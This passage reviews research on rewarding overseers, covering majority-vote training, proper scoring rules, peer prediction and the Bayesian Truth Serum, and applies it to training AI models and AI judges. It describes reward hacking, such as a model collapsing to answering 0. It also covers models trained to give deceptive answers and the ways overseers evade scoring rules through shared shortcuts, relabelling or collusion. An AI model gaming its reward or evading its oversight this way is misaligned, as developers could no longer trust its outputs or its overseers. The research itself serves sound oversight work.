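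*Co-rewarding* (2025) describes a model trained on majority vote that worked through a problem correctly and then gave 0 as its final answer. Accuracy under majority-vote training rose briefly, then fell almost to zero.

A model that gives the same answer to every question is in an uninformative equilibrium. If 60% of a model's varied answers match the majority, it earns an average reward of 0.6, while a model that always gives the same answer earns 1. Changing any single response would not increase its reward. Training kept making the matching answers more common, so the model did not need to work this out. Anyone who watched only the reward would have thought the training was a complete success, just as the principal in the first section would have preferred the overseer who always echoed.

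### Why wrong votes often do little harm

Majority-vote training does not usually lead to collapse. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) cites a run in which it raised a model's score on a set of mathematics problems from 66.4% to 85.2%. The score was based on the most common of the model's 64 answers to each problem. A vote on one problem can only reinforce the answer that was already most common, so the model must have learned something from one problem that helped it with another.

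Wilson and colleagues explain this by how training combines questions. Each training step turns the results from a batch of questions, 256 in their main experiment, into a single change to the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its answers. At ordinary batch sizes, a question's own label accounts for less than 1% of the resulting change in the model's answer to it. A wrong label therefore has little effect on the model's answer to its own question, and matters mainly if it pushes the model in the same direction as many other wrong labels.

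Suppose that 77 of the 256 majority answers are wrong, and that each error pushes the model equally hard. If the errors push in unrelated directions, they mostly cancel out, and their combined push is only about nine (√77) times as strong as a single one. If they all push the same way, it is 77 times as strong. Correct labels tend to share a direction, so in a large batch they outweigh scattered errors.

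If the pushes from errors and from correct labels are about equally strong, the misdirection that remains in a very large batch is roughly

*ε* × √(*ρ*ₑ / *ρ*g)

as a fraction of the correct push. Here *ε* is the share of questions with a wrong majority, *ρ*ₑ measures how far the errors share a direction, and *ρ*g does the same for the correct updates. With 30% of the labels wrong and errors in unrelated directions, the misdirection disappears. If the errors are as well aligned as the correct updates, it is 30% of the correct push, however large the batch.

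Wilson and colleagues measured these directions in five models at the start of training. Majority-vote errors were about as scattered as those from a random reward. Apart from sampling noise, the updates from majority voting pointed in the same direction as those from an answer key. In the first batch of the main experiment, the majority was wrong on 76 questions, but the combined update still made the right answer more likely on 82% of them.

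They then introduced errors on purpose. Reversing up to 30% of the correct labels at random made the updates smaller but did not change their direction. Reversing the same share by a consistent rule, which marked the longest correct responses wrong and the shortest incorrect ones right, ruined their direction. Scores from a trained reward model, which tend to favour the same kind of response on every question, also worked less well than the answer key.

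A habit of answering 0 is a shared error, because every question on which 0 wins the vote pushes the model further toward answering 0. Wilson and colleagues expect majority voting to fail where a model has a widespread misconception, or where training repeats the same questions until errors accumulate. Judges with correlated errors would pose the same danger if a developer used their votes as the reward.

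### When to expect progress or collapse

*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) is more pessimistic. Its mathematical analysis finds that majority-vote rewards inevitably drive a model toward giving the same answer to every question. It attributes this to shared parameters, which spread a popular answer from one question to the rest, whereas Wilson and colleagues say shared parameters cancel errors out.

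The two accounts are compatible if they describe different stages. Wilson and colleagues compared individual updates, and their equivalence held at every point they examined. But small differences can build up over a whole run, and in their own experiment the model trained with an answer key finished ahead. The Qwen2.5-3B run on science questions improved for some time before it collapsed.

The model's earlier training also matters. Among the models that Rahman and colleagues trained with majority voting, only one that specialised in mathematics kept improving, and it did so on both mathematics and science questions. Llama-3.2-3B, a general model, failed at first. It improved after they trained it on step-by-step solutions, and improved more if it had also been trained on a large amount of mathematical text. Training on the final solutions without the reasoning did not help.

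Majority voting is therefore most likely to work when a model is already fairly good at the subject, its mistakes differ from question to question, and training stops before a shared habit takes hold. It is likely to fail when the model starts with little relevant knowledge or tends to repeat the same mistake across questions. The reward rises in both cases, so a developer needs at least a few questions with known answers to tell whether training is working.

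Some researchers have tried changing the reward or the way the model learns from it. *Co-rewarding* also uses rephrased versions of the questions, which makes it harder for a model to agree with itself by accident. *Don't Peek at the Answer* keeps the reward but lets it directly reinforce only the reasoning, not the final answer.

In *JURY-RL*, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026) doubt that rephrasing is enough, because a shortcut can eventually spread to every version of a question. In their method, the majority answer is only a candidate. The proof checker Lean tests it, and responses that match it earn a reward only if the proof succeeds. If the proof fails, the method penalises the majority answer and spreads a small reward among the other answers. Models trained this way were about as accurate on single attempts as those trained with an answer key.

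Such a check is possible only when a computer can verify the answer. Otherwise, developers may have to use other reports to reward a model, for example through peer prediction, without rewarding it simply for matching them.

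## Scoring rules when the truth is later known

A principal who will eventually learn the right answer can pay overseers for accuracy instead of agreement. The accuracy bonus in Gujarat worked roughly this way, with back-checks standing in for the truth. A scoring rule rewards accuracy when the overseer reports a probability, for example that a design is sound, by basing the payment on that probability and on whether the design proves sound.

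Wang and Yu (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules from Contracts to Markets*, call a scoring rule proper if an overseer maximizes their expected payment by reporting the probability they believe. The rule is strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected payment.

The Brier score, which dates from 1950, is a strictly proper rule in the form of a penalty. If the overseer reports a probability *r*, the penalty is (*r* − *x*)², where *x* is 1 if the design proves sound and 0 if it does not. An overseer who believes the probability is *p* therefore expects a penalty of

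*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*²
= (*r* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The report does not affect the last term, and the term before it is zero only when *r* equals *p*, so an honest report gives the lowest expected penalty.

### What a dissenter earns

Suppose the principal pays the overseer $100 minus $100 times the Brier penalty. The primary agent has said a design is 90% likely to be sound, and the overseer must decide whether to repeat that figure or report 30%.

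| Overseer's report | Pay if sound | Pay if flawed | Average pay if the overseer believes 30% | Average pay if the overseer believes 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% (agrees) | $99 | $19 | $43 | $91 |
| 30% (objects) | $51 | $91 | $79 | $55 |

Dissent pays well only if the design turns out to be flawed, so an overseer who believes the objection gains $36 on average by making it, while one who objects only for show loses $36.

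Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, notes that this logic applies to people who want to maximise their expected payment and have no other stake in the outcome. Agreement pay gives the overseer another stake. If the primary agent pays the overseer 20 cents for every percentage point in the report, the best-paid report is ten points above the honest one, because small departures from the honest report reduce the expected Brier payment very little. Doubling the principal's payments would halve the distortion.

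Even an overseer who isn't paid for agreement may copy a better-informed primary agent. Suppose that sound and flawed designs are equally common, the primary agent is right 90% of the time, and the overseer's signal is right 60% of the time. If the primary agent calls a design sound, the overseer's honest estimate that it is sound is 93% with a matching signal and 86% with a contrary one. The principal can tell which signal the overseer had from a reported probability, but not from a yes-or-no answer. Looking at the case raises the overseer's average pay by only 13 cents, so if looking takes more than a moment, the overseer is better off skipping it and reporting 90%.

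Wang and Yu describe a rule that gives overseers as much reason as possible to look, when payments must stay between fixed limits. It asks whether the evidence has moved the probability above or below its starting point. In the theory section's worked example, the overseer started from a belief in A of 0.74 and would have echoed the primary agent even if paid simply for the right answer. With a limit of $1, the rule would pay:

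| Overseer's answer | If A is true | If B is true |
|---|---|---|
| A | $0.68 | $0 |
| B | $0.32 | $1 |

An overseer who has not looked expects 50 cents from either answer. A signal for B raises the expected payment for B to 59 cents and lowers the one for A to 41, while a signal for A makes A the better choice, so the overseer reports the signal. But the principal learns only which answer the signal favors, and must know the starting probability to set the payments.

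### Paying for improvement

Under the Brier score, an overseer who copies a good forecast is paid as much as the person who made it. Under Hanson's market scoring rule, people report one after another, and each receives the score of their own report minus the score of the report before it, so repeating the previous report earns nothing.

Suppose the principal starts at 50% in the design example and uses the same $100 scale.

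| | Report | Earnings if sound | Earnings if flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary agent | 90% | +$24 | −$56 |
| Overseer | 30% | −$48 | +$72 |
| Principal's total payment | | −$24 | +$16 |

An overseer who thinks the probability is 30% expects to gain $36 by reporting that instead of leaving the figure at 90%. An overseer who believes the 90% figure has no reason to change it, so the rule also doesn't encourage insincere objections.

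The intermediate scores cancel out, so the total payment depends only on the starting estimate and the last report. Here it can't exceed $25, however many overseers take part. Hanson designed the rule to combine the strengths of scoring rules and betting markets. He cites markets inside Hewlett-Packard that beat the company's official sales forecasts six times out of eight. Those markets needed people to bet against each other, but a market scoring rule works even with one participant.

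Unlike the basic payment, this one can make an overseer lose money, so a cautious overseer may prefer to echo the primary agent. It also pays little for careful confirmation. The overseer in the first section catches 80% of errors when the primary agent is wrong in 10% of cases. Starting from the primary agent's 90%, this overseer earns $81 for each error caught but only about 61 cents on average for each approval. Average earnings are about $7 a case. If checking costs more than that, the principal must offer larger stakes or a separate fee for the work.

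### Prizes for the best forecast

Many organisations simply rank forecasters and reward the winner. This seems to reward accuracy, but it also rewards being different.

Suppose ten overseers all think A is 70% likely, and those who give the right answer will share $100. If the other nine say A, an overseer expects $7 from joining them and $30 from saying B. In equilibrium, seven say A and three say B, and everyone expects $10. The three who say B have no evidence for it and think A is more likely.

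Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *The strategy of professional forecasting*, found a similar effect among forecasters who do have private evidence. In their model, a large number of people predict a quantity such as economic growth, and the closest prediction wins. An honest forecast is a weighted average of the forecaster's signal and the figure everyone expected beforehand. If *τ* is the precision of the signal and *ν* the precision of the shared expectation, where precision is one divided by the variance, the weights on the signal are:

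- *τ* / (*τ* + *ν*) in an honest forecast
- (√(*τ*² + 4*ντ*) − *τ*) / 2*ν* in the contest

Suppose everyone expected growth of 2% and one forecaster's signal points to 4%. If the signal is as precise as the shared expectation, the honest forecast is 3.0% and the contest forecast is about 3.2%. If the signal is only a quarter as precise, the figures are 2.4% and 2.8%, so the forecaster with weaker evidence exaggerates more. Rival forecasts cluster around 2%, so a forecaster who is correct with a number further from 2% shares the prize with fewer winners. According to *Forecasters’ Objectives and Strategies* (2015), exaggeration lowers the chance of winning but makes a win more visible.

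A principal who knew both precisions could infer the signal from the contest forecast, but one who took the forecasts at face value would overestimate how much the forecasters disagree. The exaggeration that Bernhardt and colleagues found among stock analysts fits both this model and the earlier ones in which experts know their own ability.

Paying experts according to how their reputation compares with a rival's creates a different problem when the truth seldom comes out. As noted in the theory section, an expert who starts ahead may then misreport to keep the lead. An example based on the model of Andina-Díaz and García-Martínez shows why. In it, some experts are always right and the others are right 75% of the time. The principal thinks the stronger expert has an 80% chance of being the type who is always right, and the weaker expert a 40% chance. Each expert's pay is their own reputation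 divided by the sum of both reputations.

If both experts seem to report honestly but disagree, and nobody learns the truth, the principal's trust shifts toward the stronger expert. The stronger expert's reputation falls from 0.80 to 0.65, but the weaker expert's falls from 0.40 to 0.11. The stronger expert's share of the trust is then 86%, compared with 64% after an agreement. The stronger expert therefore has a reason to contradict the rival if it expects the rival to follow the evidence. A better signal can increase this temptation, because it helps the expert predict what the rival will say.

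Both experts report honestly if the principal is likely enough to learn the truth. Andina-Díaz and García-Martínez also found that a fixed prize for whoever ends with the higher reputation allows honesty, because the size of the lead then makes no difference. Hanson's rule compares an overseer's forecast with the previous one, but it avoids the problem because nothing the overseer says can reduce what the earlier forecaster earns.

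### Advice that nobody tests

A scoring rule can't be applied without an outcome, and the principal's decision may prevent one. For example, if a company turns down a project, it usually never learns whether the project would have worked.

Liu and Sanyal (2012), in *When Second Opinions Hurt*, study a government that asks an expert whether to start a reform. Experts know whether they are well informed, and they want to appear so. If the government always learned the truth, they would all report honestly. But it learns the truth only by completing the reform, so less-informed experts sometimes avoid the test by hiding evidence that favours the reform.

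Suppose a second opinion arrives after the reform has begun, in time to cancel it. Cancellation also keeps the truth from being known, so less-informed experts have less to fear from recommending reform and do so more often. The resulting harm to the government can outweigh the benefit of the second opinion.

Suppose half of all reforms would succeed. A success is worth 1, a failure loses 1.4, and starting a reform loses another 0.5 that the government cannot recover. Half of the experts are always right, and the others are right 60% of the time. The second opinion is always right about bad reforms but wrong about 26% of good ones.

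| | Favourable signals that less-informed experts pass on | Government's gain per 100 possible reforms |
|---|---|---|
| No second opinion | 67% | 4.8 |
| Second opinion, if experts did not react to it | 67% | 5.1 |
| Second opinion, with the experts' reaction | 90% | 4.7 |

A second opinion that condemned only 20% of good reforms would raise the gain to 7.1. But when less-informed experts are fairly reliable, a very accurate second opinion can discourage them from making useful recommendations. Liu and Sanyal suggest that the government may do better to put someone else in charge, such as an official known to persist with reforms despite bad news.

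Lukyanov and Vlasova (2025), in *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice*, ask which experts avoid the test most. In their model, an expert recommends a risky option only if its chance of success is at least

loss from failure / (gain from success + bonus for success + loss from failure)

where the gain and loss are changes in the value of the expert's reputation. If success adds 2 units and failure removes 3, the expert needs a 60% chance. An eminent expert who gains only 1 and loses 4 needs 80%, and a bonus of 3 for success would bring that down to 50%. Senior experts would then propose fewer risky projects than juniors but succeed more often with them. This depends on failure hurting eminent experts more relative to what success gains them, and Lukyanov and Vlasova give counterexamples in which the pattern reverses.

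*Paying for Failure in Expert Advice* (Lukyanov, Vlasova and Ziskelevich, 2026) shows that a principal can encourage recommendations more cheaply by paying advisers when a recommended project fails than by paying them when it succeeds. In its example, an adviser who is just willing to recommend a project gives it a 51% chance of success, while the average recommended project has a 63% chance. To make a recommendation worth an extra $1 to the hesitant adviser, the principal could promise either $1.97 after a success or $2.03 after a failure. The success bonus would cost $1.24 per recommendation on average, because most of it would go to confident advisers who needed no encouragement. The failure payment would cost $0.75, or 39% less.

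The payment could be a promise not to dismiss or demote the adviser. The model assumes that advisers have enough of their own at stake in a project's success not to recommend bad projects just to collect the payment. Even then, the principal should not try to remove all excess caution, because the last few projects gained would be barely worth having and the payments would rise. In the example, advisers should ideally recommend any project with at least a 50% chance of success. Without the payment they require 52.5%, and the best policy lowers this only to 50.8%.

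These models imply that an overseer who can block a project may object too much, because a successful objection prevents the evidence that might have proved it wrong, whereas an approved project can visibly fail. Scoring only the projects that go ahead does not solve this by itself. If a scored report earns up to $100 and an unscored one earns nothing, the overseer has a reason to approve everything, and if the score is a fine, the overseer has a reason to block everything.

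### Rewarding a model for resisting a cue

Developers can avoid the problem of missing outcomes by training an AI overseer on questions with known answers. Wang, Zhao and colleagues did this with Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model (*Making Bias Non-Predictive*, 2026). They added a made-up claim about popularity to each question, such as "90% of people choose X". The claim pointed to the right answer half the time and to a wrong one otherwise, so on questions with two options, following it was no better than tossing a coin.

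The model received a reward for each correct answer and a smaller one for setting out its reasoning in a readable format. When the claim was misleading, the model received a bonus for answering correctly and a penalty for following the claim. When the claim was right, a correct answer earned no bonus and a wrong one brought a penalty. Wang and colleagues considered the reward for accuracy essential because independence could otherwise turn into "random contrarianism". A model that opposed every claim would look independent but be right only half the time on questions with two options.

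The table shows the model's accuracy on 432 test questions from subjects outside its training.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| No claim about popularity | 77.0% | 84.4% |
| Claim points to the right answer | 83.8% | 91.9% |
| Claim points to the wrong answer | 70.1% | 83.3% |

When Wang and colleagues trained the model only on misleading claims, it learned to oppose them, which is the machine equivalent of anti-herding. It then kept its original answer in 84.2% of cases when the claim was wrong, but in only 71.2% when the claim was right, down from 90.4% before training.

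In theory, rewarding accuracy alone should have been enough, since the claims carried no information. But it left the model almost unchanged, so the additional reward for resisting misleading claims also mattered.

Wang and colleagues also trained models to imitate written examples of correct reasoning despite a misleading claim, but this was less reliable than the reward-based method. In a sample of 50 responses from the imitation-trained models, 89% contained statements about thinking independently, but only 12% used relevant knowledge of the subject. In one, the model wrote that it should not defer to authority, but it did not work through the physics and gave the wrong answer that the supposed authority had recommended. With the reward-based method, 87% of sampled responses used relevant knowledge.

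Resistance to claims about popularity carried over unevenly to other cues. When irrelevant information favoured the wrong answer, accuracy rose from 45.9% to 85.0%, but when a supposed authority favoured it, accuracy rose only from 73.1% to 75.6%. Accuracy fell from 47.7% to 40.9% when the right answer came second in the list.

The tests used artificial cues and asked for a choice between two answers, which is much simpler than reviewing a long piece of work. A real primary agent is usually right more than half the time, so an overseer that learned to ignore its verdict would discard useful information. This loss is acceptable if the principal wants a separate signal and will combine the two reports, but not if the overseer makes the final decision.

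## Scoring rules when the truth is never known

Some judgements have no outcome to be scored against. Nobody will ever establish whether an essay deserved a B or a C, and a company that asks overseers to check thousands of designs cannot afford to test every one. The principal can then only compare the overseers' reports with each other.

Output agreement is the simplest way to score reports when the truth is never known. Two people report on the same case, and each earns a payment if their reports match. Kleros and UMA use a version that pays people for matching the majority. Output agreement can reward a dishonest report even when everyone else is honest.

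### Why hiding a fault pays

Suppose that two overseers check the same designs without seeing each other's reports, and that one design in ten has a fault. Each overseer detects a fault 80% of the time and raises a false alarm on 10% of sound designs. Out of 1,000 designs, an overseer therefore sees a fault in 170, of which 80 really have one. An overseer who sees a fault is right 47% of the time, so the chance that an honest peer also reports it is

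0.47 × 0.8 + 0.53 × 0.1 = 0.43

If each match pays $1, the overseer earns 43 cents on average by reporting the fault and 57 cents by saying "fine". The overseer does better by hiding the fault, even though this design is almost five times as likely as usual to have one.

*Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (Frongillo, Kash and Monroe, 2025) gives the condition that this example violates: whatever an overseer sees, a peer must be more likely to have seen the same thing than the opposite. With these error rates, the condition holds only if more than one design in seven has faults. Above that rate, neither overseer gains by lying if the other is honest, but both would earn more by always saying "fine", because their reports would then always match.

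Paying graders for agreement causes further trouble when evidence comes in degrees. Frongillo and colleagues consider graders whose impressions of an essay combine its real quality with personal error, both normally distributed around zero. The teacher asks them to call an essay "high" if their impression is above 0.1. A grader with an impression of 0.11 should say "high", but expects only a 48% chance that a peer's impression is above 0.1, because the peer's impression is probably closer to the average. The grader therefore says "low". When borderline graders do this, they raise the standard in use, and those just above the new standard have the same reason to say "low". Frongillo and colleagues expect the drift to continue until everyone says "low" about every essay. Only a standard of exactly zero avoids the drift, and even then any small error would start it.

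### Subtracting agreement that means nothing

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, start from the fact that people who judge cases for money have no opinion until they do the work. The principal must therefore pay them both to look and to report what they find. Their remedy uses several cases at once:

1. Each overseer judges at least two cases, and the two overseers have at least one case in common.
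2. The principal secretly picks a shared case as the bonus case, and a different penalty case for each overseer.
3. Both overseers gain $1 if their reports on the bonus case match.
4. Both lose $1 if one overseer's report on their penalty case matches the other's report on theirs.

The penalty cases are unrelated, so matches between reports on them show how often the two overseers would agree by chance. Overseers do not know how a case will count, so they must weigh both possibilities for every report. An honest peer reports a fault in 17% of all cases, which gives the following figures for an overseer who has seen a fault.

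| Report | Chance of a match on the same case | Chance of a match on different cases | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Fault" | 0.43 | 0.17 | +0.26 |
| "Fine" | 0.57 | 0.83 | −0.26 |

Reporting the fault now earns 26 cents for every dollar at stake, and hiding it loses the same amount. "Fine" is still more likely to match, but it would match most reports on any design, and the penalty removes that advantage. Two overseers who always say "fine" match on both the bonus case and the penalty cases, so they earn zero.

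*Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) gives a short proof that the rule works whenever there are two possible answers and seeing one makes it more likely that a peer saw it too. Honesty then pays more than any other strategy except an agreement to swap the two answers, which pays the same. The rule needs only two overseers and three cases.

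The rule can fail when there are three or more possible answers. Suppose overseers can say "fine", "minor fault" or "serious fault". The table uses an invented set of honest reports. It shows how much more or less often, in percentage points, each pair of answers occurs on the same case than it would by chance.

| | Fine | Minor | Serious |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fine** | +11 | −6 | −5 |
| **Minor** | −6 | +4 | +2 |
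| **Serious** | −5 | +2 | +3 |

The rule pays only for identical answers, so honest overseers earn 11 + 4 + 3 = 18 cents per dollar. If they agree to call every serious fault minor, they also collect the two +2 entries and earn 22 cents.

Shnayder and colleagues solve this with the Correlated Agreement mechanism. It keeps the subtraction but counts two answers as a match whenever they occur together more often than chance predicts. "Minor" and "serious" now match, so overseers earn the full 22 cents whether they report the two honestly or merge them. The mechanism guarantees that no strategy beats honesty and that overseers who do not look earn less, but it cannot always make overseers distinguish between similar answers.

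Shnayder and colleagues examined 325,523 peer grades from 17 online courses, covering 104 questions. The simpler rule was safe for only about a third of the questions with three possible grades, and for none with more. For about half of the 104 questions, Correlated Agreement could also distinguish every grade from the others.

The principal has to know which pairs of answers tend to occur together. If there are many cases, the principal can estimate this from half of them and use the estimate to score the other half, so that overseers cannot influence the rule that applies to their own reports.

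### Turning a report into a forecast

Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser had introduced peer prediction in 2005 with a method that needs only one case. The principal works out what each report implies about a peer's report and scores that implied forecast with a proper scoring rule:

payment = score of P(peer's report | own report), given what the peer actually says

In the fault example, a principal who hears "fault" from an overseer forecasts a 43% chance that the peer will also report a fault. If the principal hears "fine", the forecast drops to 12%. Suppose the overseer's payment is $100 minus $100 times the Brier penalty. An overseer who has seen a fault believes the 43% figure, so reporting the fault earns $75.50 on average, compared with $65.73 for saying "fine". An overseer who has seen no fault also loses about $10 on average by lying.

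*Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016) identifies two weaknesses. The principal must already know how common each signal is and how the signals are related, and the overseers must share those beliefs. Other equilibria also exist, and they often pay more than honesty. In the example, two honest overseers earn an average of $87.27 each, while two who always say "fine" earn $98.63.

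### Answers that are more common than expected

The Bayesian Truth Serum, which Dražen Prelec published in 2004, removes the need for the principal to know these probabilities. It asks a large group of people for their own answer and for a prediction of how everyone else will answer. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, use a version that is equivalent to

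score = log(*x*ₖ / *y*ₖ) + Σⱼ *x*ⱼ log(*p*ⱼ / *x*ⱼ)

Here *k* is the answer a person gave, *x*ₖ is the share of the group that gave it, *y*ₖ is the geometric mean of the shares that members predicted for it, and *p*ⱼ is the share the person predicted for answer *j*. The first term rewards an answer that is more common than the group expected. The second term penalizes inaccurate predictions and is zero if the prediction is exactly right.

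Suppose many overseers with the same accuracy as before examine one design. Those who see a fault predict that 43% will report one, and the rest predict 12%. If the design has a fault, 80% will report it, but the group's mean prediction is 33%. An overseer who reports the fault then scores log(0.80/0.33) = 0.88 on the first term.

| Answer | First term if there is a fault | First term if there is none | Average for an overseer who sees a fault |
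|---|---|---|---|
| "Fault" | +0.88 | −0.29 | +0.26 |
| "Fine" | −1.14 | +0.06 | −0.50 |

An overseer who sees a fault has reason to think others will underestimate how many people see it, because those who miss it will predict a low number. So the honest answer can pay better even when the overseer expects to be in the minority.

The method still assumes that everyone starts with the same beliefs and reasons correctly about probabilities. Its guarantee also requires a very large group, as Dasgupta and Ghosh point out, but many principals can afford only two or three overseers. Later versions work for small groups but need further assumptions or restrict the possible answers. When the two terms are weighted equally, the scores always add up to zero, so the method only moves money between overseers, and the principal has to pay for their time separately.

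### Markets that settle themselves

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, adapt Hanson's market scoring rule, under which each person earns the improvement over the previous forecast. Their version measures the improvement against the market's last forecast instead of the truth:

payment = Σᵢ *r*ᵢ log(*q*ᵢ / *q*′ᵢ)

For each possible outcome *i*, *q*ᵢ is the overseer's forecast, *q*′ᵢ the one before it and *r*ᵢ the last one.

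In the earlier example, the primary agent says a design is 90% likely to be sound and the overseer says 30%. If later forecasters bring the figure to 20%, the overseer earns 0.2 × log(0.3/0.9) + 0.8 × log(0.7/0.1) = 1.34 units. If they bring it to 95%, the overseer loses 0.95 units. If everyone repeats the previous forecast, the market pays nothing.

The last forecaster has seen every earlier report, so their forecast can stand in for the truth. But an overseer whose report influences that person has a reason to overstate the evidence, because the payment is larger when the last forecast is both close to the overseer's and nearly certain. Srinivasan and colleagues show that enough independent evidence arriving later removes this incentive. Under their formula, with the accuracy in the fault example, an overseer is guaranteed to do best by reporting honestly if the others are honest and about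 ten more report afterwards. The market can close at random after any report, and the last few people receive a flat fee because too few people report after them.

The proof assumes that everyone starts with the same beliefs, that their errors are independent once the truth is fixed, and that every signal carries some minimum amount of information. It leaves out the effort of gathering evidence. Srinivasan and colleagues consider tests with real participants the most important next step.

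### How groups can still beat the rules

An uninformative equilibrium is still an equilibrium when the scoring rule makes it unprofitable. Under the multi-case rule, if everyone else always says "fine", an overseer who checks each case carefully still earns nothing. Experiments with people have given mixed results on how serious this is. Shnayder and colleagues find the evidence that it matters compelling, but cite one study in which it did not appear to be a problem, perhaps because there were too many possible answers for people to coordinate on one.

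A group could also agree to swap the labels, saying "fault" for every sound design and "fine" for every faulty one. Their reports would carry the same information as honest ones and earn the same pay. Kong and Schoenebeck proved that if the principal does not know the underlying probabilities, no rule in a very broad class can always pay more for honesty than for every such relabelling. They consider relabelling unnatural and risky, because it requires extreme coordination and pays no more than honesty. A principal who knows the true answer to even a few cases would notice the swap.

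Shared shortcuts are a more practical danger. Suppose both overseers skip the designs and say "fault" whenever the file is longer than average, which is true of half the files. They always match on the same case and match half the time on different cases, so they earn 50 cents per dollar at stake, while honest overseers earn less than nine cents. The proof that people who do not look earn zero assumes that their reports are unrelated to the case, and using a cue such as length breaks that assumption. Overseers who honestly make the same mistakes, like the AI judges with correlated errors, are also paid for agreeing on them. The principal cannot tell from the reports alone whether two people share evidence or an error. Shnayder and colleagues mention a proposal to check a random sample of reports against the truth, which requires the principal to establish the truth at least occasionally.

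The payments may also be too small to make looking worthwhile. Under the multi-case rule with two answers, an honest overseer with an honest peer earns on average

2*π*(1 − *π*)(*d* − *f*)²

per dollar at stake, where *π* is the share of designs with a fault, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate. In the example this is 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.7² = 0.088, or 8.8 cents. If checking a design costs an overseer $4 in time, the principal must put about $45 on each match. If only one design in 100 has a fault, the figure rises to about $412. The average payment is still only $4, but an honest overseer could lose the whole stake on a single unlucky comparison and may prefer not to take part.

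### Scoring AI answers by what they share

Developers face the same problem when they evaluate or train an AI model on questions whose answers they do not know. They usually ask another model to judge quality, but a persuasive answer can fool the judge. Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, instead asked an AI overseer whether two responses came from the same source, such as two summaries of the same document. One of their measures resembles Dasgupta and Ghosh's subtraction. It is the rate at which the overseer recognises pairs from the same source, minus the rate at which it wrongly links pairs from different sources.

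Robertson and Koyejo tested whether such scores could separate faithful responses from problematic ones after attacks that made responses artificially uniform. They report the area under the curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Their measure scored between 0.70 and 0.77, while AI judges of quality scored between 0.54 and 0.67. They warn that the guarantee can fail if responses share useless material.

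Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, used peer prediction for training as well. Several models answer a question, and a separate model, which they call the expert, estimates how likely each answer is. An answer *A* earns

log P(*B* | *A*) − log P(*B*)

for each other answer *B*. If the expert gives *B* a probability of 2% on its own and 6% after reading *A*, then *A* earns log 3, or about 1.1. The expert never has to say which answer is better, so it can be much weaker than the models it scores.

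Qiu and colleagues first trained Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the answer with the higher peer prediction score. The expert was SmolLM-135M, a model about one sixtieth the size. The second round of training recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than using the verdicts of a 7-billion-parameter AI judge.

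A larger expert did not necessarily produce better scores. The table shows how closely each answer's score tracked whether the answer was correct, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

| Parameters of the expert or judge | Peer prediction | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 500 million | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

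Qiu and colleagues explain that a strong expert can work out much of the answer alone, so other models' answers help it less. That would account for a weak relationship, but not for a negative one, in which the expert gives higher scores to wrong answers. The results also varied by subject. The correlation between average score and average accuracy across topics was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

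It also needs enough honest participants. With four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, the scores favoured honesty when one participant was deceptive, but favoured deception when two or three were. With a 360-million-parameter expert, the scores favoured honesty more consistently, though results were mixed when three of the four participants were deceptive.

### A truth serum for models that flatter

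Mytsyk and colleagues used the Bayesian Truth Serum to reduce sycophancy, a model's tendency to adopt the user's stated opinion. They trained SmolLM3-3B, a small open-weight model, on 800 true-or-false questions, each with a user's opinion attached. The model answered every question 64 times, each time also predicting what percentage of people would say "true". They used the truth serum to score the 64 responses against each other, without the correct answers. Training then made the higher-scoring responses more likely, using the same group-based method as the experiments with majority-vote rewards.

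On 100 new questions, the share of answers that changed when the user expressed an opinion fell from 23% to 4%. Accuracy under that pressure rose from 80% to 93%. Mytsyk and colleagues compared this form of peer prediction with other forms and with methods that train on the correct answers.

| Training method | Trains on correct answers | Answers that changed under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 23% |
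| Bayesian Truth Serum | No | 4% |
| Peer Truth Serum | No | 8% |
| Robust Bayesian Truth Serum | No | 34% |
| Robust version with a fixed total payment | No | 23% |
| Reward for correct answers | Yes | 5% |
| Synthetic examples with unreliable user opinions | Yes | 1% |
| Adjusting only the parts linked to sycophancy | Yes | 3% |
| SMART, which searches for good reasoning | Yes | 17% |

Each result comes from a single training run, so differences of a few points mean little. The truth serum used about 80 times as much computing power as training on synthetic examples and did no better, so it is of interest mainly where correct answers are scarce.

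The result did not carry over well to other models. In the same test, none of four other small models improved by a statistically significant amount, and three became slightly more sycophantic, although at least one had little room to improve. In longer conversations where the user kept pushing back, all five models held their position longer on average, and the increase was statistically significant for three of them.

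### Whether the proofs apply to trained models

An equilibrium proof considers one person changing their report while everyone else stays honest. In training, all 64 responses come from the same model, so each update shifts them together, as if the whole group had agreed on a new strategy. Mytsyk and colleagues prove that, in a large enough group and under their assumptions, a sycophantic answer earns less on average than an honest one, but they state that this does not prove training will make the model less sycophantic.

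Experiments by Mytsyk and colleagues give more reason for caution. The robust truth serum made sycophancy worse, despite its stronger guarantee that honesty is an equilibrium even in a group of three. Peer Truth Serum worked well, although it has the weakest guarantee of the methods they compared. It rewards a response for matching another, and the reward is larger if the answer has been rare. Mytsyk and colleagues conjecture that this larger reward reduces sycophancy because it lets an honest answer outscore the sycophantic ones around it. But the robust truth serum also bases each score on only two other responses, so its rewards are noisier, and that alone could explain why it failed.

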